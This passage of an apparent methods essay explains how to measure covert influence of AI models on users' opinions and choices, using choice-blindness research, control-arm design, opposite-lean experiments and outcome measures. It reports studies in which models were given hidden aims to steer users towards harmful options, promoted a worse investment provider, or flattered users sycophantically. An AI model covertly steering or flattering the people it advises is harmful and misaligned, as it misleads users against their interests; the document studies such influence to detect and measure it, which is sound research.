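Even so, people can notice a swap without reporting it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer, and swapped the choice in eight of thirty rounds. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. After the researchers explained the swaps, participants picked out 84% of them from a sheet showing all the pairs, and wrongly picked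 out less than one other pair each on average. They identified most of the swaps they had not reported earlier, and their pupils had widened at those too. Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

That is good evidence that participants in this experiment noticed swaps without saying so, but it may not apply to the card trick. Here they had five seconds to look at the wrong picture before they spoke, and a computer error is easier to believe in than a photograph that changes as it is passed across a table. Before explaining the experiment, Grassi and colleagues asked whether there had been anything special about it, and 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps. When Johansson and colleagues asked a similar question after the card trick, they found only one new detection. If most of their participants had noticed and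 kept quiet, more of them would probably have said so when asked.

A wider pupil also doesn't prove that the person was aware of the swap, since people may react to a change without being aware of it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found that many people in Argentina who flagged neither of their two altered answers were still less confident in them than in their unaltered ones.

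Inattention is a less likely explanation. Participants in the moral survey read each reversed statement aloud, and the experimenter then repeated it as a question. In an early computer version of the face task, eye tracking showed that 18 participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, but they detected only 37% of the swaps.

But people can look carefully at a picture without comparing it with what they remember. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 students and added an interview after one of the choices where the picture had been swapped. The picture stayed face down for 17 to 45 minutes while the interviewer asked the student about the moment of choosing, including where they had looked first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided. The student then turned the picture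 over. Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. Counting only immediate detections, the rates were 32% and 10%.

The result suggests that a quick choice leaves a memory that people could check against but usually don't. It doesn't show that students without the interview had noticed more than they said, because the interviewer knew which pictures were false, and going over a choice for half an hour would strengthen anyone's memory of it.

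Weak opinions explain some of the misses. People caught more reversals of moral statements they had rated strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals when the original rating was at either end of the scale. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, average confidence was 77 out of 100 for answers that people corrected and 58 for those they did not. But in the election study, people who described themselves as politically engaged, or as generally certain of their views, were no more likely to make corrections.

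### What raises or lowers detection

Other studies have also found choice blindness, but at very different rates. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. Participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61% of their altered answers, but 72% of participants missed at least one of three alterations. Voters in *Depolarizing American voters* corrected 12% of altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. The first experiment used a paper trick, while the second used a procedure less like a magic trick, so participants may have found it easier to attribute the changes to a technical fault. The two experiments also differed in the number of alterations and in whether people explained themselves aloud or in writing, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

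In the original face study, people detected more swaps when they had more time to choose. People also become watchful once they have caught one swap, so researchers often discard all data after the first detection. Higher stakes have made less difference. In the experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people did not report more swaps when they had a chance to win a voucher, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no effect of personal relevance in younger people.

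The consequences of accepting a false answer also vary. The Argentine experiment reproduced the choice blindness found in the Swedish election study, but not the effect on voting intentions. None of its participants agreed to change their intended vote, even those who had accepted a full set of answers favouring the opposite vote.

### From altered answers to AI conversations

Few researchers have tried the method with AI. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI replies and chose the better one, as paid raters do when companies train chatbots. In four of the twenty rounds, the next page showed participants the reply they had rejected as if it were their choice and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

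The written reasons suggest that people remembered more than this. AI raters, whose classifications Wu had checked by hand, traced 34.5% of the reasons to the reply the person had chosen and 21% to the one on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to place. Wu interprets the reasons that matched the person's own choice as a sign of implicit memory. Some of the people who gave them may also have decided earlier and typed their reasons without rereading the page.

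In that experiment, participants chose between two texts written by someone else, without any conversation. No published study appears to have had an assistant misstate a user's earlier opinion or add a false one to a summary of her views. Assistants could easily do either. If the bank's assistant ended a chat by saying wrongly that Ana had favoured the fixed-term account from the start, the Swedish experiments suggest that she might not correct it, and that her view might then move a little towards that account.

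Choice-blindness experiments falsify the record of an opinion that has not yet changed, whereas an ordinary persuasive chat can change the opinion and leave the record intact. To notice either change, people would have to compare what they see or think now with a memory of their earlier answer. The experiments show that people often lack such a memory or don't use it, so a gradual change of mind could plausibly go unnoticed. The experiments can't show that a chat changed anyone's mind, or that people fail to notice when an assistant is arguing with them.

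### A test with true and false records

To test whether people recognise their own answers after a chat, a researcher could show them a record of their pre-chat answer that is sometimes false. Participants would rate the fixed-term account some days before the chat, talk to an assistant that either leans one way or is even-handed, and then rate the account again. They would have to give the second rating before seeing any record, because a false record can itself change opinions.

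The researcher would then show each participant her "earlier rating", randomly choosing either the correct figure or one that is wrong by 20 points. The researcher would also randomly assign her one of two wordings. With the ordinary wording, she would see the figure, a question about what led her to it and a button for changing it. With the inviting wording, she would read that some records contain errors and that she can earn a bonus for saying correctly whether this one does.

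Someone who remembers her rating but goes along with what the screen shows will stay quiet under the ordinary wording and speak up when the wording invites her to. If she has forgotten her rating, she can't reliably spot a false record under either wording.

The test includes true records because people invited to find errors become suspicious of correct figures too. Let r be the share of people who can tell whether the record is right and act on it, and let g be the rate at which everyone else challenges a record, true or false. People then challenge false records at a rate of r + (1 − r)g and true ones at a rate of (1 − r)g, so the difference between the two rates is r. The results in the table are invented.

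| Wording | Challenged a false record | Challenged a true record | Difference (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Inviting | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

Here 20% of people object without encouragement, another 25% can tell that the record is wrong but object only when invited, and 55% can't tell even then. If each of the four percentages came from 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 25% would run from about 10% to 40%.

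That middle group may include both people who noticed the error but deferred and people who searched their memory only because they were invited to. To tell them apart, the researcher could ask another random group to type in their earlier rating before they see any record. If Ana types 45 and a minute later accepts a record of 65, she has deferred, because she had just produced the right figure. Recalling the rating would make an error easier to spot, so this group can't show how often people would object without that help.

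The leaning assistant creates another difficulty because it can move people's views closer to the false record. Suppose the chat moved Ana from 45 to 70, and she is shown a false record of 65. If she has forgotten the 45 and guesses from her current view, she might accept the 65, though she would have been more likely to dispute the true record. The researcher should therefore raise half of the false records by 20 points and lower the other half by 20, so Ana would see either 65 or 25. If people who have forgotten become steadily more likely to challenge a record the further it is from their current view, the distortions from raised and lowered records cancel out on average. If people accept 65 much more readily than 25 after the leaning chat, but not after the even-handed one, they are judging the record by what they think now.

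Each participant should see only one false record, because catching one would put her on guard against the next. The researcher should tell the participant about the alteration and show her the real answer before she leaves, because false answers still affected people's views a week later in the Swedish experiments.

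## Building a comparison that reveals the effect

Since Ana can't reliably report what the bank's assistant did to her, a researcher has to randomly assign savers to different conversations, or to none, and compare the groups. The effect the experiment measures depends on what the comparison group gets.

### What each control arm isolates

Suppose 70% of savers choose the fixed-term account after talking to the assistant that favours it. A researcher could compare them with any of five other groups. The figures below are invented.

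| Control arm | Share choosing the fixed term | Gap from the leaning chat | What produces the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 40% | 30 points | Everything about having the conversation |
| Placebo conversation, about holidays | 41% | 29 points | Discussing savings, with a lean |
| Even-handed chat about both accounts | 50% | 20 points | The lean |
| The leaning assistant's arguments as static text | 60% | 10 points | Getting the arguments in a conversation instead of on a page |
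| Chat that leans towards easy access | 45% | 25 points | The difference between the two leans |

The no-chat arm shows what would happen if the bank switched its assistant off. But it is a poor baseline for measuring the lean, because the chat also gives savers information and makes them think about their money for ten minutes. In the table, even the assistant that favours easy access leaves more people choosing the fixed term (45%) than no chat does (40%), perhaps because some savers had never heard of fixed-term accounts. If the no-chat arm were the only comparison, both assistants would appear to promote the fixed term.

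A placebo conversation takes as long as the real one and is about as tiring, so comparing the two removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the AI's lean from the effect of discussing the topic.

An even-handed chat about the two accounts holds the topic constant, so comparing against it comes closest to measuring the lean's influence on Ana as defined. This control is also the hardest to build. An assistant could make the same number of points for each account, but if the fixed term is better for most savers, equal praise favors the other account. People who don't know which version they are reading can score the transcripts for balance, though this only replaces the researcher's judgment with theirs.

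Comparing a conversation with static text shows whether the conversation adds anything to the arguments. A simple list of arguments is an imperfect match, because an assistant chooses its arguments in response to what the person writes. Researchers can get closer by pairing each reader with someone who had the chat and showing the reader the replies that person received, so that both see the same words but only the person in the chat can respond.

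### Two assistants with opposite leans

Researchers can avoid deciding what counts as balanced by using two assistants that lean in opposite directions and flipping a coin to decide which one each saver gets. Call the fixed-term account A and the easy-access account B. Let p₁ be the share choosing A after the assistant that favours A, and p₂ the share choosing A after the assistant that favours B. The effect of swapping one lean for the other is

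p₁ − p₂.

The same result can be written in terms of the follow rate, f, which is the share of all participants who choose whichever account their own assistant favoured. In the first group that share is p₁. In the second it is 1 − p₂, because following the assistant there means choosing B. If the groups are the same size, the follow rate is the average of the two:

f = ½[p₁ + (1 − p₂)].

Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives

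2f − 1 = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose 100 people talk to each assistant, and A is chosen by 70 people in the first group and 45 in the second. The effect is 25 percentage points. Its standard error is √[(0.70 × 0.30)/100 + (0.45 × 0.55)/100], or 6.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly plus or minus 13 points (1.96 standard errors). The 70 people in the first group who chose A and the 55 in the second who chose B followed their assistant. That is 125 out of 200, a follow rate of 62.5%, and 2 × 0.625 − 1 again gives an effect of 0.25, or 25 points.

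A follow rate of 50% means no average effect, even when nearly everyone prefers the same account. If 90% of savers would choose A whatever the assistant said, then 90% of the first group and 10% of the second will appear to follow, which averages 50%. The coin flip is essential because an assistant that always favoured A would have a 90% follow rate among these savers without influencing any of them.

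The formula needs adjusting when the groups differ in size. If 160 people had talked to the first assistant and 40 to the second, with the same percentages choosing A, the pooled follow rate would be 134 out of 200, or 67%, and the formula would give 34 points instead of 25. Averaging the two groups' follow rates corrects this, rather than pooling the people.

The same principle applies to more than two options. When a researcher picks the favoured option at random from k equally likely ones, the follow rate without influence is 1/k on average. Salvi and colleagues randomly chose a fifth of their e-books to be sponsored, so about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored title by chance.

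The follow rate of 62.5% includes savers who would have chosen the same account with either assistant, so it isn't the share of people influenced. If nobody reacted against the advice, these savers made up most of those who followed it. In that case, 25% of all savers would choose whatever their assistant favoured, 45% would choose A regardless and 30% would choose B regardless. The experiment can't show whether anyone did react against the advice. If some people did, more must have gone along with it to produce the same 25-point difference. At most, 30% would choose the opposite of whatever their assistant favoured, and 55% would choose what it favoured.

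The 25-point effect also doesn't show how much each assistant contributed. Adding the even-handed group from the table, where 50% chose A, would separate it into 20 points from the first assistant and five from the second, but with 100 people per group, the five points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin of error on the main effect from 13 points to five would take about 700 people per group. Without using participants' earlier answers, a study would need about 13,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues estimated for their eight-week covert chatbot.

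### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues ran an experiment with a supposedly neutral adviser as its control. They randomly gave 233 people one of three versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each participant considered three hypothetical decisions, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful in different ways. One harmful fitness tracker, for example, resembled an online scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and sale only by pre-order. Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

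The neutral adviser had instructions to give unbiased help and serve the user's interests. The second adviser had a secret scoring system that awarded 100 points if the user ended up with one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three had the user's personality profile.

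| Adviser | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved towards the best option | Personal: moved to a harmful option | Personal: moved towards the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These percentages of decisions come from the results in the 2025 preprint. Its abstract gives 62.3% instead of 61.4% and 35.8% instead of 28.3%, which would make the gap for purchases 26.5 points rather than 33. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases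 and 20 for personal decisions, and that the hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't, and they make large effects sound larger. For example, a rise from 30% to 70% multiplies the odds by more than five but only slightly more than doubles the share.

In the neutral group, where the model had no hidden aim, more than a quarter of purchase decisions still moved to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues suspect that biases in the model contributed. Some ratings would probably have changed anyway when participants rated the options a second time.

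The neutral adviser was not a balanced control either, because it tried to help its users, and nearly a third of their purchase decisions moved towards the best option. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm done by the other adviser with the good done by the neutral one, much as the opposite-lean estimate combines two leans. A fourth group that rated the options twice, with a placebo conversation in between, would have separated the two effects.

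The main result is large enough to withstand doubts about the sample. The 699 decisions came from 233 people, or about 39 people for each adviser in each type of decision, and one person's three decisions are likely to be similar. Even if each person's three decisions provided no more information than one, the 33-point gap would have an interval of about plus or minus 21 points, which excludes zero. The finding that manipulation tactics added nothing is much weaker. Even if every decision is treated as independent, the data are compatible with the tactics adding about ten points to harmful shifts in purchases.

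### Arguments in a conversation or on a page

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) is the best-known test with a static-text arm, though it involves writing rather than dialogue. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays, some with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences, as email programs do. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

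In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group had no help. Another used a writing tool that offered suggestions of about 24 words favouring testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a list of AI-generated arguments for testing before writing unaided. Afterwards, the people who had used the tool were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than the group that had no help. The list had a smaller effect than the tool.

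That rules out the explanation that the tool merely informed people of arguments they hadn't considered, but it doesn't prove that interaction made the difference. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the researchers generated the list before the experiment, so it could not respond to what people were writing. The tool also showed its arguments throughout the task rather than once at the start.

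Participants who accepted no suggestions, about 30% of those with the tool, also moved towards its position. This suggests that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift people's views, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because those who refused them may have felt differently about testing from the start.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and four topics. The tool's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. The views of participants who used the tool again moved towards its position, while the control group's did not. Neither warning some participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling others straight afterwards detectably reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of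 those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced."

The experiment tested only one lean per topic, so it couldn't compare opposite leans on the same question. Its precursor, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, made that comparison. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned 1,506 people to write about social media with no assistant, with one that argued social media is good for society, or with one that argued it is bad. Both the posts and the answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, so the evidence didn't rest only on the writers' self-reports.

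These results may not carry over to chats. A person who uses a writing tool writes a text in her own name, and writing it can itself change her mind, as in Bem and McConnell's essay experiment. Ana reads arguments from the bank's assistant but doesn't present them as her own. The size of the effect in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its size in the other.

### The lean an assistant has by default

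In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the assistant's lean. To measure a lean that an assistant already has, they need something to compare it with, but there may be no version of the assistant without that lean.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia summaries of historical events with summaries written by GPT-4o. In this Yale-led study, 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. GPT-4o wrote one version with no political instruction, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored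 the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 SD |

The default summaries made opinions slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but this comparison can't establish which text is neutral. A reader who thinks Wikipedia leans liberal would conclude that the default summaries lean further, while one who thinks it leans conservative might call them balanced. The texts may also differ in style or choice of facts. The liberal and conservative versions make a cleaner comparison because both came from GPT-4o. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart.

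The default effect is also uncertain. With four groups of about 480 people, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27 SD. Shu and colleagues found no detectable effect of the default summaries when they looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. An effect in the whole sample has to exist in at least one of these groups, so most likely it is small enough to show up only when all the readers are counted together.

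The choice of events probably made an effect easier to find. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that better-known events, such as the attacks of September 11, would probably have produced no effect because people already have firm views about them. Participants also read a finished text instead of asking questions, so the study measured the effect of an assistant's default wording but not anything a conversation might add. Newer models may also lean differently.

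### What participants believe about their partner

The same words can have a different effect depending on who people think wrote them. Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial view. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that participants who thought their partner was an AI argued less and moved further towards its position.

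The proposed explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose mind they can't change. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for their own view, so those who argue less are easier to persuade. Further experiments fit this account. Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants got a message they couldn't answer.

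A study that passes its chatbot off as a person may therefore underestimate how much it would influence people who know they are talking to a chatbot. The one-way result also makes the static-text arm harder to interpret. Without a conversation, the assistant can't respond to the person, which should make it less persuasive, but the person also can't argue back, which could make the text more persuasive. These two effects could offset each other, so the chat and the text could appear equally persuasive even if both effects are present.

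Researchers can vary what they tell participants about the assistant's lean in the same way. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Only the banner above the chat differed between the four groups: no label, a notice that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or that warning plus a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how it affected their judgment of the dispute. Because all four groups used the same flattering chatbot, the comparison isolates the effect of the labels. Measuring the effect of the flattery itself would require a group whose chatbot didn't flatter.

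### Recording views before the chat

Random assignment makes a comparison fair without a pre-test, and the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared only the opinions people gave afterwards. But a pre-test makes the estimate more precise. If savers' ratings before and after the chat correlate at .8, the earlier ratings account for 64% of the variation in the later ones. Adjusting for the earlier ratings lets a study with 100 people in each group match the precision of an unadjusted study with about 280 in each.

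A baseline rating taken just before the conversation, as in Sabour and colleagues' study, gives the most accurate starting point. But a saver who has just rated the account at 45 may stay near 45 to look consistent, or may guess what the study is about. Williams-Ceci and colleagues took the baseline for their second experiment weeks earlier, so participants had time to forget their answers. With a gap that long, some people don't come back, and views can change for unrelated reasons. Neither problem biases the comparison if the researcher assigns people to groups after they return, though those who return may not be typical.

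A researcher who suspects that the pre-test changes the result can give it to a random half of each group. If the lean has a smaller effect on people who took the pre-test, giving a first answer probably made them less likely to change it.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Ana's researcher could compare savers' ratings, choice of account, confidence and deposits, and could also analyze young savers, old savers or people who chatted longer separately. If there are no real effects, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one that passes the usual test for statistical significance. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the main outcome, planned comparisons, number of participants and rules for excluding people before they collect data.

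Williams-Ceci and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments. Shu and colleagues also preregistered theirs, and they used a statistical correction that makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Preregistration stops researchers from picking the control arm after seeing which one gives the larger effect, but it does not improve a badly chosen control arm.

### People who leave early

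Dropout can undo random assignment. Suppose neither leaning assistant influences anyone, and in each group of 100 savers, half would choose the fixed term and half easy access. The assistant that favours the fixed term irritates people who want easy access, and 20 of them close the window. Of the 80 who remain, 50 choose the fixed term, or 62.5%. In the other group, 20 people who want the fixed term leave for the same reason, and 30 of the remaining 80 choose it, or 37.5%. The measured effect is 25 points, as in the earlier example, although the assistants changed nobody's choice.

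Both groups lost 20 people, so comparing dropout rates would not have revealed the problem. The researcher also has to check who left, using their ratings from before the chat. The best remedy is to find out what the missing people chose. The bank can see which account they opened even if they abandoned the chat, and a survey can ask for one final rating before someone leaves. Failing that, the researcher can calculate the smallest and largest possible effects. The effect would be zero if all the missing savers had chosen the account their assistant opposed, and 40 points if they had all chosen the one it favoured.

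Participants who drop out before the chat bias the comparison less than those lost later. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, 72 of the 326 people who registered left after the initial survey. They had not yet talked to an adviser, so an adviser can't have caused them to leave. The researchers also disqualified 19 people who completed the study but didn't follow its guidelines. Exclusions at that stage are riskier, because an adviser can affect how people behave in the study and therefore who gets excluded.

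### Assistants that abandon their lean

An assistant instructed to favour one account may not do so. When Jakesch and colleagues tested their writing assistant, an instruction at the start of the text was enough until a participant argued strongly for the other side, at which point the model continued in the participant's direction. They fixed this by inserting a hidden reminder of the assigned position just before the participant's last sentence. They also checked the assistant's output directly by having people label a sample of its suggestions as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither.

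For a chat, raters who don't know the assigned lean can read a sample of transcripts and say which account the assistant favoured. Suppose each assistant favours the wrong account in 20% of its conversations, at random. The measured difference will then be 60% of what it would be if every conversation favoured the assigned account, because the 20% that favour the wrong one cancel out another 20%. An observed effect of 25 points would correspond to about 42 points without those errors.

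The lapses are unlikely to be random. If a chatbot tends to give way to people who argue with it, as the writing assistant did, its failed conversations will mostly be with savers who already had firm views. Dropping those transcripts would leave the more persuadable savers and exaggerate the effect. The researcher should analyze everyone in the group the coin flip assigned them to, report how often the assistant kept to its lean, and fix the instructions before the next experiment.

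## Choosing outcomes that do not depend on self-knowledge

Savers can report their current opinion without knowing that it has changed. Ana rated the fixed-term account at 45 before the chat and 70 after it. She only had to give her current view each time, and the researcher calculated the difference. Repeated ratings can therefore detect influence that savers would miss if asked about it directly, as long as a control arm shows how much the ratings would have changed anyway.

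Ratings have weaknesses of their own. People answer carelessly or say what they think the researcher hopes to hear, and someone who rates an account highly may not deposit money in it. Other outcomes, such as choices with money at stake, avoid some of these problems but bring new ones.

### Building an attitude scale

A single rating is noisy. Ana might put the account at 66 one minute and 74 the next without having changed her mind, and averaging several questions cancels out some of that noise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a UK AI Security Institute study, scored each political attitude as the average of three items from 0 to 100. For the savings account, a researcher could ask how far Ana agrees with four statements:

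- A fixed-term account would suit my savings.
- The extra interest is worth the wait.
- I would recommend a fixed-term account to someone in my position.
- It would bother me to have my money locked away for two years.

The last statement is worded in the opposite direction so that people who agree with everything don't get a high score. The researcher subtracts its answer from 100 before averaging. If Ana answers 70, 80, 60 and 30, her score is (70 + 80 + 60 + 70)/4, or 70.

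The gain from extra items depends on r, the correlation between any two of them. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people and not from noise. For the average of k items it is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If the items correlate at .5, one item has a reliability of .5 and four together have .8. Noise spreads people's scores out, which makes an effect look smaller in SD units. A true effect of 0.30 SD would show up as 0.21 SD with one item and 0.27 SD with four, and the one-item study would need 1.6 times as many people as the four-item study to detect it.

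A pre-test with the same items widens that gap. If people's real views are stable, the correlation between their first and second scores equals the scale's reliability, so the first score explains 25% of the variation in a single item but 64% in the four-item average. After adjusting for the pre-test, the one-item study needs 3.3 times as many people as the four-item study. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) argues that combining at least two such practices makes experiments much cheaper.

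Researchers often hide the items they care about. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, describe a study of racial attitudes whose participants thought it was about "people and places in the news", and another that saved a key question for the last of several surveys. Ana's four statements could appear among twenty about pensions, cash machines and banking apps. The extra items also serve as a check. If the assistant never mentioned pensions, views on pensions should not differ between the groups. If they do, the chat may have put people in a more agreeable mood instead of changing their view of the account.

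Researchers can place the pre-test in what looks like a general survey about banking, some days before the chat. Even without these precautions, people's wish to stay consistent with their earlier answers seems to distort results little. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, ran six studies and found that asking the same question twice made estimates much more precise with little or no bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated six classic political experiments with three types of sample and largely confirmed this, but found that asking twice slightly shrinks effects. A researcher who asks twice is therefore more likely to underestimate an assistant's influence than to find influence where there is none.

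### A choice with a right answer

Ratings can't show whether the assistant left anyone worse off. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used a choice in which one option was always better. In the experiment, at the University of Bayreuth, participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They decided how much to put into an index fund every period before they saw the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B took 6 units and 3%.

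If someone invests x units a period, the payout is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B. A is better at 50 units (43.7 against 42.7), but B is better at 100 units (91.2 against 89.2). The market multiplies both figures by the same factor, so the better provider stays better whatever the index does and however much the person dislikes risk.

Some participants got no advice, and 63.7% of them chose the better provider. The rest talked to an adviser, either a chatbot or another participant, who promoted a randomly chosen provider.

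| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a neutral introduction | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot introduced as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Human without financial training, paid for success | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

The first chatbot introduced itself neutrally but, like the others, had instructions to promote one provider, so the experiment had no even-handed chat. People's results were 29.3 points worse when the chatbot promoted the worse provider than when they got no advice. The harm from the bias was probably larger than that, because an even-handed chatbot would have helped people. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model to find the better provider in 1,000 test cases, it was right 99% of the time.

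Chatbot advice also swayed people who would have chosen well on their own. Among those who had invested enough for B to be the better provider, 87.7% picked it without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutrally introduced chatbot promoted A. Users of the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, standing in for the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice, but not which choice would earn it. They followed the chatbot about as often as everyone else.

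This outcome needs no self-report, but the stakes were tiny. With average market returns, picking the worse provider cost participants about 3p if they invested 50 units a period and about 6p if they invested 100. They could not easily have worked out how small the loss was, and many presumably tried to choose well, but people might check the arithmetic more carefully if they were investing their life savings.

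### Donations, signatures and the step from attitude to action

The AI Security Institute study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its first three experiments, AI models and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy. The models moved attitudes by about 14 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat on a non-political topic, while elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points.

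In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Compared with the control arm, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. Participants also rated their partner's tactics, but these ratings were less informative than the donations. Although the AI had instructions to rely on facts about what donations achieve, participants rated it above the fundraisers on all fourteen questions about tactics. The gap was largest for help with planning when and how to act. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the high ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

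Signing a petition is free but puts a person's name to a cause, while donating from a bonus costs them money they have just received. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted people as signing a petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button. In the first of two experiments, with 8,000 people, a persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points and donations to the organisation behind the petition by 8p. In the second, with 9,950 people, it raised signing by 19.7 percentage points.

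Attitude shifts did not predict these actions. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition had a correlation of only .05 with the effect on signing. Across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was .18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others.

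With so few data points, the correlations are uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from −.5 to .5 for the first and from −.6 to .8 for the second, so a moderate link is still possible. The correlations also compare versions of the chat, not individuals, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

A further analysis by Tappin and colleagues suggests why the two outcomes diverge. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. If the same holds for savings, an assistant could get a saver who already likes the fixed-term account to open one without changing her rating. A study that recorded only ratings would miss this influence. Recording only new accounts would also miss some influence, such as that on a saver who now likes the idea but has no money to deposit yet.

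### Later writing and reaction times

A week after the chat, the researcher could ask Ana to write a few lines of advice to a friend with similar savings. Raters who don't know which assistant she used would record which account she recommends and whether she mentions the withdrawal penalty. Her own ratings can't show that she left the penalty out, which may be the clearest sign that her assistant rarely mentioned it. Ana should write without AI help, since an assistant's suggestions would put its words in her text even if she disagreed with them. She should also give her ratings first, since writing the advice could change them.

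Reaction-time tests measure how quickly people respond instead of asking for their opinion. In the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people use two keys to sort words into categories as fast as they can. Ana would press the same key for fixed-term accounts and pleasant words in one round, and the same key for fixed-term accounts and unpleasant words in another. If she is faster in the first round, the researcher infers that she associates the account with good things.

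The scores are too noisy to be much use for judging one person. A 2020 review by Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between two sittings of the test at about .5. The scores are also weakly linked to behaviour, and the link is weaker still between changes in the two, which a study of influence needs to measure. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies of attempts to shift such measures and found no sign that changes in the scores led to changes in behaviour.

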